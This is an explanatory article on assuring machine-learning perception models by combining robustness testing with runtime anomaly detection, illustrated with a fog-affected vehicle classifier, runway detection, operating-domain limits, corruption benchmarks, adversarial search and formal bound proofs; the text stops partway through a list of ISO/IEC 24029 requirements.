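# Combining robustness testing and anomaly detection to assure machine-learning models

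## What robustness testing and anomaly detection each show

Robustness testing and anomaly detection are two ways of dealing with the errors of a machine-learning model, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In robustness testing, engineers disturb the model's inputs in specified ways and by specified amounts before release, and measure how well the model keeps working. In anomaly detection, a separate component called the anomaly detector scores each input, or the model's response to it, while the model is in use, and rejects those whose score is beyond a limit.

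Robustness testing and anomaly detection are both used in assurance, the work of giving a regulator, a customer or a firm's own safety staff good grounds to rely on a system. This work usually produces an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls it the most widely used way of showing that a system meets its safety requirements. Assurance cases often include both robustness results and detector results. The two bear on different questions, but they are easily mistaken for the same kind of evidence.

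### A classifier in fog

For example, a car might have a forward camera and a classifier, a model that labels each image "vehicle ahead" or "road clear". The developers trained the classifier mostly on pictures from clear days, but a customer drives the car into fog.

The training pictures are a sample from a distribution, which is the full range of pictures the camera might deliver and how often each kind occurs. In this distribution, bright, sharp pictures are common, haze is less common and dense fog hardly occurs. An input unlike those that the training data represent is out-of-distribution (OOD). Hodge and colleagues give fog heavier than the designers anticipated as an example of a shift in the distribution. Such fog changes how a lorry looks in the picture, but the correct answer is still "lorry".

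Fog is also a corruption, a non-malicious disturbance of the input, like noise, blur or a sensor fault. To test the classifier against it, the developers need the same scenes with and without fog, which are hard to get from real weather. Real fog also brings dimmer light and different traffic, so a drop in accuracy on foggy photographs could have several causes. *FogDrive* (2026), a data set made with the driving simulator CARLA, contains four versions of every scene, one in clear air and three with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. The objects and their positions are the same in every version, so any loss of performance between versions is due to the simulated fog.

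To get a result from such a test, developers must first specify which changes the model should withstand and how well it must still perform. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, count a model as robust if variations within a specified domain of changes do not push its performance below a permitted level. This robustness domain consists of the disturbances, with their ranges, under which the model must still perform acceptably. For the car, it might include fog that reduces visibility to as little as 100 metres. The permitted level follows from the target tolerance, which is the largest change in the model's output that the system can accept. For a model that estimates an angle, the tolerance is a number of degrees. A classifier's answer either changes or does not, so its developers usually state how much accuracy must remain.

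A common way to report the outcome is the robustness score, which Ben Braiek and Khomh define as accuracy on the disturbed inputs divided by accuracy on the clean ones. If the classifier is right on 96% of clear pictures and on 84% of the same scenes at 100 metres, its score is 0.84 / 0.96, or 0.875. The score should always be reported with both accuracies, because a poor classifier can score higher than a good one. A classifier that is right on 60% of pictures in clear air and 57% in fog scores 0.95, although it is less accurate than the first classifier in both conditions.

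An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually by a small amount, to make a model err. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe noise, invisible to a human, that makes a model label a harmless mole as malignant. Other attacks are visible, such as sunglasses worn to defeat face recognition. An attacker looks for a model's weak points, whereas corruptions such as fog occur regardless of them, so a good score against corruptions is weak evidence about attacks. A developer who expects attackers has to test for attacks separately.

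### Where the robustness score stops

A robustness score covers only the conditions the developers tested. If they tested fog but not low sun, they learn nothing from the test about low sun, and they may learn little even about fog.

*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) compared two fog tests on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. One used the five fog severities of ImageNet-C, a standard collection of corrupted photographs. The other varied the fog along a physical scale of visibility. Accuracy changed by 2.2 percentage points over the five standard severities, pooled over models and tasks, and by 55.4 points over the physical scale, falling to the level of guessing. The standard severities correspond to median visibilities of 110 to 55 metres, and these models began to fail only in thicker fog. A developer who ran only the standard test would have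 reported that the models were nearly immune to fog. The standard severities are also an imprecise measure of fog, since severities 3 and 4 share the same setting for the amount of fog, and the equivalent visibility fell steadily from the first severity to the fifth for only 52% of the images.

Wider testing would have caught this gap but would not remove the second limit. Test results show how the classifier performs under given conditions, but they don't give the car a way to detect those conditions on the road. Suppose the developers have established that the classifier is reliable down to 100 metres of visibility and unreliable below 70. This helps the driver only if something on board can distinguish 100 metres from 70.

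### What an alarm means

The simplest anomaly detectors measure a few properties of each picture, such as brightness and the number of sharp edges, and compare them with the values in the training data. Fog blurs edges, so foggy pictures get unusual scores. If a picture's score crosses a set threshold, the detector rejects the picture and the system switches to its fallback, which might be another sensor, a controlled stop or a request to the driver to take over.

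Anomaly detection has the advantage that nobody has to list the conditions beforehand. A detector that reacts to washed-out edges may also react to smoke or a smeared lens, even if no one considered either. It may still miss a condition that does not affect the properties it measures, so its coverage is wider than the test list but limited.

An alarm shows that an input is unusual. Whether the model would get that input wrong depends on the model scope, which is the set of inputs on which the model is correct, whether or not they resemble its training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that models often handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and sometimes fail on familiar ones. A detector can therefore raise a false alarm, by rejecting an input the model gets right, or miss an error, by accepting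 an input the model gets wrong.

Dario and colleagues counted both for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. For their heaviest simulated fog, with a detector that compared each image's appearance with the training images, the shares work out as follows per 1,000 images:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detector accepts | 41 | 12 (missed errors) |
| Detector rejects | 666 (false alarms) | 281 |

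Engineers use three of the four cells, each with its own name, to compare detectors. The safety gain, here 0.281, is the share of all inputs on which the model errs and the detector rejects. The residual hazard, 0.012, is the share on which the model errs and the detector accepts. The availability cost, 0.666, is the share on which the model is right and the detector rejects.

The detector stopped 281 of 293 errors, a very good result when judged by residual hazard, but it did so by rejecting nearly every image. The network had read seven in ten of the rejected images correctly. In the lightest fog, the same detector at the same setting missed 153 of 242 errors and still raised 311 false alarms. Moving the threshold would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other, and the detector would still measure how unusual an image is rather than whether the network misread it.

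Dario and colleagues think a high rejection rate is tolerable because such corruptions are relatively rare in practice, though they also conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. How rare the corruptions are depends on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input or condition occurs in real use. An airport with foggy winters has a different profile from one in a desert. Dario and colleagues also restrict their system to clear daylight, so foggy images lie outside its operating domain, the conditions under which its designers mean it to work. One can argue that a detector should reject such images even if the network would have been right about them, but the count of 666 false alarms is based only on whether the network was right.

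### Missed and late alarms on the road

Missed errors are the more dangerous kind, and they have occurred on real roads in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) sets out the US road-safety regulator's concerns about Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it added a "degradation detection system" to detect when the cameras' view was too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA identified nine crashes in glare, airborne dust and similar conditions, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the detector might have affected three of the nine crashes.

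The nine crashes are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published the number of drives in fog or glare on which the warning came in time. NHTSA also suspects under-reporting. But the case shows that a correct alarm can come too late to help. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes a framework for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, in which designers give each monitored condition a threshold, a required response and a deadline, because detecting a problem doesn't help once it is too late to intervene safely. When the fallback is a human driver, the deadline has to leave the driver time to look up, understand the scene and brake.

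NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), part of an investigation still open in July 2026, asked Tesla for two sets of facts under separate headings. The first, performance by condition, is robustness evidence and covers the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The second, recognition, covers which poor-visibility conditions the system detects, how many seconds pass before it alerts the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. Good answers under the first heading would not make up for bad ones under the second, because a camera that detects objects well at 100 metres of visibility does not help a driver who gets no warning at 40 metres.

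### Four zones

Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) place robustness testing and anomaly detection on one diagram, which divides the situations a system may meet into four zones. The diagram appears in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, a white paper from the chipmaker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS. They adapted it from *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021). A car that drives into steadily thickening fog passes through all four zones.

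The car starts in the nominal zone, the conditions for which the developers designed the model. When haze first appears, the car enters the robustness zone, where disturbances are mild and the model still performs acceptably. Robustness testing provides evidence for both zones, using the clean test set for the nominal zone and the disturbed test sets for the robustness zone. In thicker fog, the car enters the resilience zone, where the model's outputs are no longer reliable but the system as a whole does not fail, because the detector flags the problem and the fallback takes over. In the failure zone beyond it, both the model and its protection fail, and people may be harmed.

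The third zone exists only if the whole chain works. If the detector misses fog that defeats the classifier, or raises the alarm only a second before impact, the car is in the failure zone, however ordinary the fog. The border between the third and fourth zones therefore depends on the threshold, the fallback and the time available as much as on the weather, and a developer can move it without changing the model. After a motor-control experiment in which no single detector caught every type of disturbance, Scholz and colleagues recommend using other system-level checks alongside a detector, which they do not consider sufficient on its own.

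Some errors occur at the centre of the robustness zone, although this picture suggests that they begin at its edge. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign that the model never learned because of how its developers tuned the training. An image of that sign on a clear day is neither disturbed nor unusual, so a fog test will not expose the gap, and a detector that compares images with the training data may not flag it. Ordinary accuracy testing has to find such errors, and the assurance case has to account for those that remain.

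### The order of work

In a combined process the robustness results come before the detector's settings. Until the developers know where the classifier begins to fail, they have no good reason to put the threshold at one density of fog and not another. The order is as follows, with a return to an earlier step whenever a later one turns up a result that the system cannot live with:

1. Set the limits: the operating domain, the robustness domain, the target tolerance, and the inputs that the system must reject.
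2. Test the model across the robustness domain and some way past its edge.
3. Derive the detector's targets from the results, so that it stays quiet where the model holds up and rejects where the model fails.
4. Test the model and the detector together, and count missed errors and false alarms.
5. Estimate how often the combined system will fail unnoticed in real use.
6. Write the assurance case.
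7. Keep the evidence valid after deployment, and repeat the earlier steps when the model, the sensors or the conditions of use change.

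## Deciding which inputs the model must handle and which it must reject

Before developers test a model or tune a detector, they have to sort the possible inputs into three groups: inputs the model must handle, inputs the detector must reject, and borderline inputs that the system may either handle or reject.

For the car in fog, the developers might require the classifier to work at a visibility of 100 metres or more, and the detector to reject every picture taken at a visibility of less than 70 metres. They need the border zone in between because no detector measures visibility exactly. If the detector's estimate can be off by up to 15 metres, a threshold of 85 metres ensures that it accepts every picture with visibility above 100 metres and rejects every picture with visibility below 70 metres. If the border zone were narrower than 30 metres, this detector could not meet the requirement.

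The model also has no clear point at which it starts to fail. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) tested five image classifiers on 1,000 photographs degraded in ten ways, each at ten strengths. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, although the shape of the decline varied with the type of damage and the classifier. Lohn suggests that certifiers grade inputs by their distance from the training data, estimate how often each grade will occur, and set a required performance for each. The border zone needs a required performance too, because the detector will accept some of the images in it.

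### Where the operating domain, the training data and the model scope overlap

To decide whether the model must handle or reject an input, developers need to know whether the input is inside the operating domain, whether it resembles the training data, and whether it is in the model scope (the inputs the model gets right). Dario and colleagues draw these as three partly overlapping sets. The table gives an example for each region. Most of the examples come from Hodge and colleagues, who use a traffic-sign detector for European roads.

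| Operating domain | Training data | Model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Familiar | Right | A common European sign in daylight |
| Inside | Unfamiliar | Right | A robot that learned to avoid collisions under white ceilings also avoids them under a black one |
| Inside | Unfamiliar | Wrong | A rare sign that appears in only a few training pictures |
| Inside | Familiar | Wrong | A sign in the training pictures that the model failed to learn |
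| Outside | Either | Either | A Chinese sign |

The model must handle the case of the robot under the black ceiling, because the ceiling's colour has nothing to do with avoiding collisions. A detector that reacts to any unusual feature would stop the robot, so Hodge and colleagues want detectors that ignore features irrelevant to the task.

As *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out, classifiers usually misclassify some of their training examples, so they can be wrong even on familiar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that developers should judge a detector by the errors it stops. In their experiments, very good results at spotting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and did not show which detector was best at stopping errors.

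Developers would need the correct answer for every possible input to reject exactly those the model gets wrong, so Dario and colleagues call this definition of the model scope purely theoretical. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a definition that a system can check in flight. It counts an input as in scope if the model's internal state contains the meaningful features on which its final stage relies. A picture may look normal and produce a confident answer without activating those features, in which case the system should discard the answer. The model can still compute a wrong position from the right features, so this test complements a count of actual errors.

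Hodge and colleagues also sort errors by cause. They mark off the operating domain within everything the system could meet, and then the part of that domain that the model covers. Gaps in the data leave part of the domain uncovered, as with the rare sign. Errors inside the covered part come from the model's structure or its training, as with the sign it failed to learn. Collecting more pictures may fix the errors on the rare sign but may do nothing for a fault in the training procedure.

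These works use the terms differently. Hodge and colleagues count the unlearned sign as out-of-distribution with respect to the model, whereas Dario and colleagues would call it an in-distribution error. A requirement to "reject out-of-distribution inputs" covers that sign only under the first usage, so the assurance case should state which usage applies.

The Chinese sign belongs in the "reject" group even if the model reads it correctly because, as Hodge and colleagues note, the safety case offers no guarantee outside its assumed operating domain.

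### Writing a limit that someone can check

Dario and colleagues define the operating domain of their runway detector partly by "clear daylight and no adverse weather conditions". This phrase doesn't specify what to measure or at what value the weather becomes adverse. The geometric part of their definition is much better. It places the aircraft between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side, with further ranges for roll, pitch and yaw. Satellite positioning and motion sensors can supply all these values during a landing.

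A complete limit specifies the variable, its permitted range, how the system will measure it, and how much output error is tolerable within that range. A weather limit for the runway detector might require visibility of at least 5 kilometres, as reported by the airport's instruments. It could limit the error by requiring a minimum overlap between the box the model draws around the runway and the true box. Dario and colleagues divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and require a result of at least 0.7, which is stricter than the usual 0.5.

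A system may have to handle inputs that the model inside it must reject. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes a component that helps to control an aircraft during take-off. The component's domain runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. In the example, there are too few recorded take-offs below sea level to train a model on, so the model's domain starts at 0 feet. If the aircraft takes off from a runway 500 feet below sea level, the model must not receive the input, but the component must still handle it, for instance by switching to a conventional function.

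Kaakai and colleagues also show how a list of ranges can be wrong although each range looks sensible:

- The ranges can allow impossible combinations. Mach 0 at 15,000 feet would mean an aircraft standing on a runway at that height, and no such runway exists.
- A range can be too narrow. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the developers must either exclude them or extend the range to, say, Mach 0.5.
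- A variable can be missing, such as air temperature.

A missing variable is the hardest of these problems to notice. The Mach number is the aircraft's speed divided by the local speed of sound, which rises with temperature, so the same speed gives a lower Mach number on a warm day. If the developers recorded their data in cooler air, the model can respond as if the aircraft were flying under different conditions, even when the altitude and Mach number are both within range. A detector that checks only those two values will not flag the input. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if the system could detect such a case, its designers would already have included the variable. A check on the model's output may catch some of the consequences, but the main protection is a thorough search for variables during development.

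Detectors need equally definite requirements. Hodge and colleagues recommend stating a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". For the car, the developers might require the detector to reject at least 99% of pictures taken below 70 metres and at most 2% of those taken above 100 metres, leaving the border zone out of both counts. They need both figures because a detector that rejects everything would meet the 99% requirement. The figures are provisional until the robustness tests show how much protection the model needs.

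### Training data outside the operating domain

Once developers have written down the limits, they can check their data against them. Dario and colleagues did this with LARD, a public data set of runway images for landing systems. Of its 12,212 training images, all synthetic, only 7,868 (about 64%) lay inside the operating domain they had defined.

The check covered only the position and attitude of the aircraft, because LARD has no record of weather or lighting. At most 64% of the images therefore meet the whole definition. The figure also depends on the definition used, so it doesn't show that LARD is a poor data set for other uses.

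If developers build a detector from all the training images, it learns to treat the 4,344 images outside the domain as normal, and it may then accept approaches that the system should reject. Dario and colleagues removed these images before training. Such images may still be worth keeping in the model's training set, since Kaakai and colleagues allow a model's domain to extend beyond the system's domain to make the model more robust. Developers could keep them there and leave them out when building the detector.

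Dario and colleagues make a common simplification by placing the training distribution entirely inside the operating domain, because safety authorities recommend collecting data to match a domain specified beforehand. They acknowledge that the two need not be related. In LARD, however, more than a third of the images fell outside the operating domain.

### Limits from experts and limits from data

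Experts usually write the operating domain early in a project, and they may not know how its variables interact. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from records of operation instead. Their method gives every recorded condition a bell-shaped score, which is 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, it combines the scores α₁ to α_N from all N records:

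α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If one record contributes 0.6, another 0.5 and the rest nothing, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The condition counts as inside the domain if this score reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues use held-out records to set the threshold so that it excludes no more than a chosen share of similar conditions. When they also have examples of unacceptable conditions, they narrow the nearby bells until the scores at those examples fall below a set limit.

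The method was tested on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose intended domain was already known. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside that domain, but it also rejected many conditions that the system should handle. At a threshold meant to exclude 10% of valid conditions, it accepted only 59% of the conditions inside the domain for vertical avoidance and 46% for horizontal avoidance. The 10% applies to conditions distributed like the records, and the records did not cover large parts of the domain.

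The shape of the boundary matters too. A simpler method encloses all the records in a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them. When Christensen and colleagues cut a region out of the vertical-avoidance domain, the hull still accepted 54.7% of test points from that region. Their method accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% after they supplied points from the region as examples of unacceptable inputs.

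Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived domain includes unsafe conditions found in the data and leaves out valid conditions missing from it. If a fleet's drivers often go too fast in rain, for example, fast driving in rain will lie inside the domain. They offer the method as a support for expert work, and it is most useful as a check on the domain the experts define. Developers may need more data if the experts permit a condition that the records lack. If the records contain a condition that the experts exclude, someone has to decide whether the system will meet it in use. The score also falls smoothly near the boundary, so a system can use it to give a warning there before it has to reject an input.

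Both kinds of domain should include how often each condition occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both testers covered every animal on the list, but a German customer would see an accuracy of 90.7%, because Germany has about four cats for every three dogs. Wiesbrock therefore attaches probabilities to the conditions in a written domain, including dependencies such as the one between season and temperature.

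### When a system cannot decline to act

An input belongs in the "reject" group only if the system has something better to do than follow the model. Lohn argues that many systems have no such alternative. A car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger, so it must either swerve or keep its course, however strange the image. Lohn says the same of military systems that have lost communications and cyber defences that act too fast for a person to intervene. For such systems, detection is "of some but limited value".

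The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 grades a hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises, and how easily someone can control it. For a frequent and life-threatening hazard, the standard assigns level B if a driver can easily control it and level D, the strictest, if control is difficult or impossible. Lohn equates these levels with roughly one failure in ten million hours and one in a hundred million hours. Removing the driver can therefore require a failure rate about ten times lower.

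One reply, which Lohn accepts, is that when a camera system flags its own output as possibly unreliable, the decision might be based on radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. How much this helps depends on how often the system falls back on other sensors and whether the sensors fail independently. If the camera and the radar each fail in one in ten difficult scenes, both fail in one in a hundred when their failures are independent, but in perhaps close to one in ten when the same heavy rain causes both failures.

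Developers can also restrict where the system operates, for example by keeping driverless cars to dry, sunny regions. Under ISO 26262, a life-threatening hazard that nobody can control drops from level D to level A if the situation becomes very rare. With this restriction, the car needs a fallback less often, but it still needs one when the weather changes during a journey.

Designers can also build a fallback that needs no person. Hodge and colleagues describe a learned controller with a switch that calculates which states the machine could reach in the next moments, and passes control to a separate safety controller if any of them looks dangerous. They also describe FORTRESS, which uses large pre-trained models to work out a fallback for a mobile robot during operation. FORTRESS accepts a plan as safe if it is not close to a known failure state, so its protection against unknown kinds of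 failure is less certain.

These replies weaken Lohn's objection for systems that have independent sensors or a safe way to stop. If a system has neither, the developers have to move the input from "reject" to "handle" and show by testing that the model handles it correctly. The objection grows stronger as systems become more autonomous. Hodge and colleagues note that the operating domain of a car meant to drive itself anywhere is the whole real world, so the model cannot reject any conditions as outside it.

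Whether the model must handle an input or can reject it may also depend on where the system is operating. A driverless car in dense fog may be able to stop safely on a wide hard shoulder but not in the fast lane of a motorway. Its developers must then either make the classifier work well enough in fog for the fast lane or keep the car out of that lane whenever fog is likely.

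## Testing the model's robustness

Once the developers have decided that the classifier must work at a visibility of 100 metres or more, they can test whether it does. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe a test procedure from Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy machine learning. It starts from a requirement that names a disturbance, its strength and the largest deviation the system can tolerate. Engineers then take these steps:

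1. Apply the disturbance to a copy of the test set.
2. Run the model on the original and on the altered copy.
3. Compare the difference between the two results with the tolerance.
4. If the model misses the tolerance by a little, weaken the disturbance step by step until the model meets it.

If the model misses the tolerance by a wide margin, Awadid and Robert see no point in continuing. Stopping there is reasonable if developers only need to know whether the model passes, but those who also have to set a detector need to know how performance falls over the whole range, including where the model fails. Confiance.ai's partners tried the procedure on weld inspection and demand forecasting, among other uses, but the results are confidential.

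### From a list of disturbances to a curve

The disturbances come from the robustness domain, and each should represent something that can happen to the system. Confiance.ai's tools simulate a vibrating camera with blur, electrical interference with added noise, and a failing sensor with missing pixels or lines. Where possible, developers should measure the strength of each disturbance in physical units, such as metres of visibility.

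For the car in fog, suppose the developers have 1,000 scenes, each at seven visibilities, and require an accuracy of at least 80%. The results might look like this:

| Visibility | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Clear air | 960 |
| 200 m | 930 |
| 150 m | 900 |
| 100 m | 840 |
| 85 m | 790 |
| 70 m | 690 |
| 50 m | 540 |

Linear interpolation between the results at 100 and 85 metres gives an accuracy of 80% at about 88 metres, the best estimate of the limit of the classifier's tolerance. With 1,000 scenes, each measured accuracy is uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points. The developers can therefore say that the classifier meets the requirement at 100 metres, but they can't be sure that it fails at 85.

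The net loss of 120 right answers at 100 metres may hide a larger change. The classifier might have got 135 scenes wrong that it got right in clear air, and 15 right that it had got wrong, in which case the label would flip in 150 scenes out of 1,000. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents DeepBench, a tool for testing models in specialised domains, which reports how often the label flips as well as the accuracy.

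Weakening a disturbance until the model passes is a sound test only if weaker disturbances do less harm. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested vision-language models on "glass blur", which distorts a picture as frosted glass would. They found that, on average, the mildest setting did the most harm and the strongest did the least. An engineer who tested only the strongest setting could pass a model that fails at the mildest, so every disturbance needs testing across its whole range.

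### Corruption tests

A corruption test samples disturbances the developers expect and measures the model's average performance under them. The best-known example is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), it applies 19 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to the whole ImageNet validation set, each at five severities.

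The usual summary score for robustness to corruptions is the mean corruption error. For each corruption, testers add up the model's error rates over all severities and divide the sum by that of a reference model, originally the network AlexNet. They then average the ratios over all corruptions. If a model's error rates under blur are 10%, 20% and 30% and the reference model's are 20%, 40% and 60%, its ratio for blur is 60/120, or 50%. The score is useful for ranking models, but testers cannot use it to show that a model meets a requirement, because it depends on the reference model and good results under one corruption can offset bad results under another.

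Saxena and colleagues tested 11 openly available models under 49 types of disturbance, most at three severities, which gave 133 settings. The table shows some of the average losses for the nine models in their main comparison, on 869 questions sampled from MMBench, a test of visual understanding.

| Disturbance | Strength | Average loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower brightness | High | 1.6 |
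| Conversion to greyscale | On or off | 3.2 |
| Solarisation, which inverts the bright tones | Low | 5.6 |
| Glass blur | Low | 8.1 |
| Colour inversion | On or off | 10.1 |
| Turning the picture upside down | On or off | 10.3 |

A person would hardly notice some of the most harmful disturbances. Depending on the model, 64% to 90% of the low-severity settings lowered performance by no more than one point. But for every model, at least one of all 133 settings lowered performance by between 26 and 34 points. An average would hide this loss, so developers should set a requirement for each disturbance as well as for the average.

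A model can also look robust because it hardly uses the picture. Saxena and colleagues checked for this by asking the same questions without the picture. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test of reasoning about pictures, the model Qwen3-VL-4B answered 31.5% of questions correctly with the picture and 24.4% without it. Across the 133 settings, disturbing the pictures raised its accuracy by about half a percentage point on average. This gives a robustness score slightly above 1, but the model has little accuracy to lose when pictures are disturbed because even clean ones help it so little.

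Comparisons between different sets of pictures need more care than comparisons between altered copies. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an object detector that scored 65.6 out of 100 on COCO, a standard set of photographs, and 66.4 on COCO-O, which shows the same classes of object in six unusual kinds of picture. The unusual styles are unlikely to have helped, but COCO-O contains different pictures, which may be easier in other ways. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a measure for such cases called effective robustness, which is how far a model's result on the new set exceeds what its result on the original set would predict, given how a large group of other models performed. By this measure, the DINOv3 detector scored 36.8 and its best competitor scored 34.7.

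How the test pictures are chosen also matters. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested 13 models on 849 questions under 19 corruptions at five severities, a total of 80,655 altered picture-question pairs. The collection deliberately includes many pictures on which corruption changes the models' behaviour, so it is good for studying how models fail but gives no estimate of how often they fail on ordinary pictures.

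A good result in a corruption test therefore supports a claim about the model's average performance on pictures like those in the test set, under the types and strengths of disturbance tested. With more tests, a good result can support a claim of a lower failure rate, but some rare combination of pixel changes might still make the model fail.

### Searching for the worst case

An adversarial test looks for that rare combination. Given a picture x with the correct label y, the tester searches for the change δ that makes the model's error as large as possible without exceeding a stated size ε:

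maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, and the loss L grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, often measured as the largest change to any single pixel. A common limit for small colour pictures is 8 steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

The standard search method is projected gradient descent. It calculates in which direction each pixel should move to increase the loss, moves all pixels a small step in that direction, brings any that have gone too far back to the limit, and repeats. A small made-up network shows how it works and how it can go wrong. The network has two inputs, a and b, and computes

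h₁ = max(0, 2a − b)

h₂ = max(0, a − b)

s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.2

If s is positive, the network answers "vehicle ahead". For a picture with a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, h₁ is 1.3, h₂ is 0.5 and s is 0.6, so the network answers correctly.

Suppose an attacker may change each input by up to 0.4. At the starting point, lowering a reduces s, while a small change to b has no effect because it changes h₁ and h₂ equally. The search therefore lowers a to 0.4 and leaves b unchanged. It stops at s = 0.2, with the answer still correct. However, if the attacker also raises b to 0.7, h₁ falls to 0.1 and h₂ to 0, so s is −0.1 and the answer is wrong. The search missed this because no small change to b along its path reduced s. Testers reduce the problem by starting the search from many random points, but they can't rule it out.

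The example also shows why random disturbances and searches give different results. If random noise spreads the inputs evenly over the permitted square, the model gives a wrong answer only once in 256 tries on average. A developer who tests a hundred random disturbances will therefore probably find no failures, even though an attacker needs only one.

Testers usually report how many pictures the model gets wrong at a fixed ε. If a classifier is right on 960 of 1,000 unaltered pictures and the search finds alterations that make it misclassify 400 of those, its accuracy under attack is 56%. This is an upper limit, because a better search might find more errors. Any wrong answer the search finds is a confirmed error that a developer can examine, but finding none is weak evidence of robustness unless the search was thorough.

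Even a thorough search covers only changes within ε. Dense fog changes many pixels by far more than 8 steps, so a model may still fail in fog even if the search finds no errors. An attacker who knows that the system has a detector may also look for an input that the model gets wrong and the detector misses.

### Proving that no input in a region fails

Formal methods use mathematics instead of trials to show that no input in a stated region changes the model's output. One of the simplest, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network with a range and calculates the lowest and highest values each step can produce.

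For the small network, suppose the change to each input is at most 0.1:

1. a lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and b between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. h₁ is lowest when a is low and b is high, which gives 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0. It is highest when a is high and b is low, which gives 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6.
3. In the same way, h₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
4. s is at least the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂ minus 0.2, which is 1.0 − 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.1.

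A few lines of arithmetic prove that s cannot fall to zero, so the model outputs "vehicle ahead" for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

With changes of up to 0.2, the same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.4 for s, which is too low to prove robustness, but s never falls below 0.4 in this region. The calculation is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which occur at different values of a and b.

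One remedy is to divide the region into smaller pieces and calculate bounds for each. Sixteen squares with sides of 0.1 are enough to prove the result here. This cuts the range of each input into four, but for ten inputs the same division would produce over a million pieces, and a picture has thousands of inputs. Practical tools use tighter bounds and divide only where necessary, but the amount of computation still limits what they can prove about large networks.

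ISO/IEC (2023), in the second part of their standard on the robustness of neural networks, list three possible results of a formal method: a proof, a counterexample, or no conclusion. They also distinguish local from global properties. A local property concerns inputs close to one test picture, such as a network labelling that picture "car" at every rotation within 5 degrees. Proving this for one picture does not prove it for another. A global property holds for all possible inputs. Engineers can state one more easily when each input has a meaning, as in a system that avoids collisions between aircraft, than for pictures, where it is hard even to say which combinations of pixels are valid.

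A proof that the output does not change also doesn't show that the output is correct. If the classifier overlooks a lorry in the original picture, a proof may show that it overlooks the lorry in every slightly altered copy too. As in an adversarial test, the choice of region matters. A proof for small, independent changes to pixels is little evidence of robustness to fog, so developers would need a formula for fog and a proof over its range of densities.

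### What ISO/IEC 24029 covers

ISO/IEC 24029, the standard series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, has two published parts and a third in draft. Part 1, a technical report by ISO/IEC (2021), gives an overview and sets out a workflow of stating the goals, planning and running the tests, analysing and interpreting the results, and deciding whether the model has met the goals. It groups the methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones, with field trials and expert judgement among the empirical methods. According to the report, known ways of making networks resist adversarial examples work only to a certain degree. Part 2 covers formal methods.

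Part 3 covers statistical methods, which include both corruption tests and adversarial tests. The draft by ISO/IEC (2025) would require developers to do the following:

- justify a threshold before the assessment and count the model as robust only if the loss of performance, or the share of failed tests, stays below it;
- test each disturbance separately where possible, and also test meaningful combinations, which for the car might be fog at dusk;
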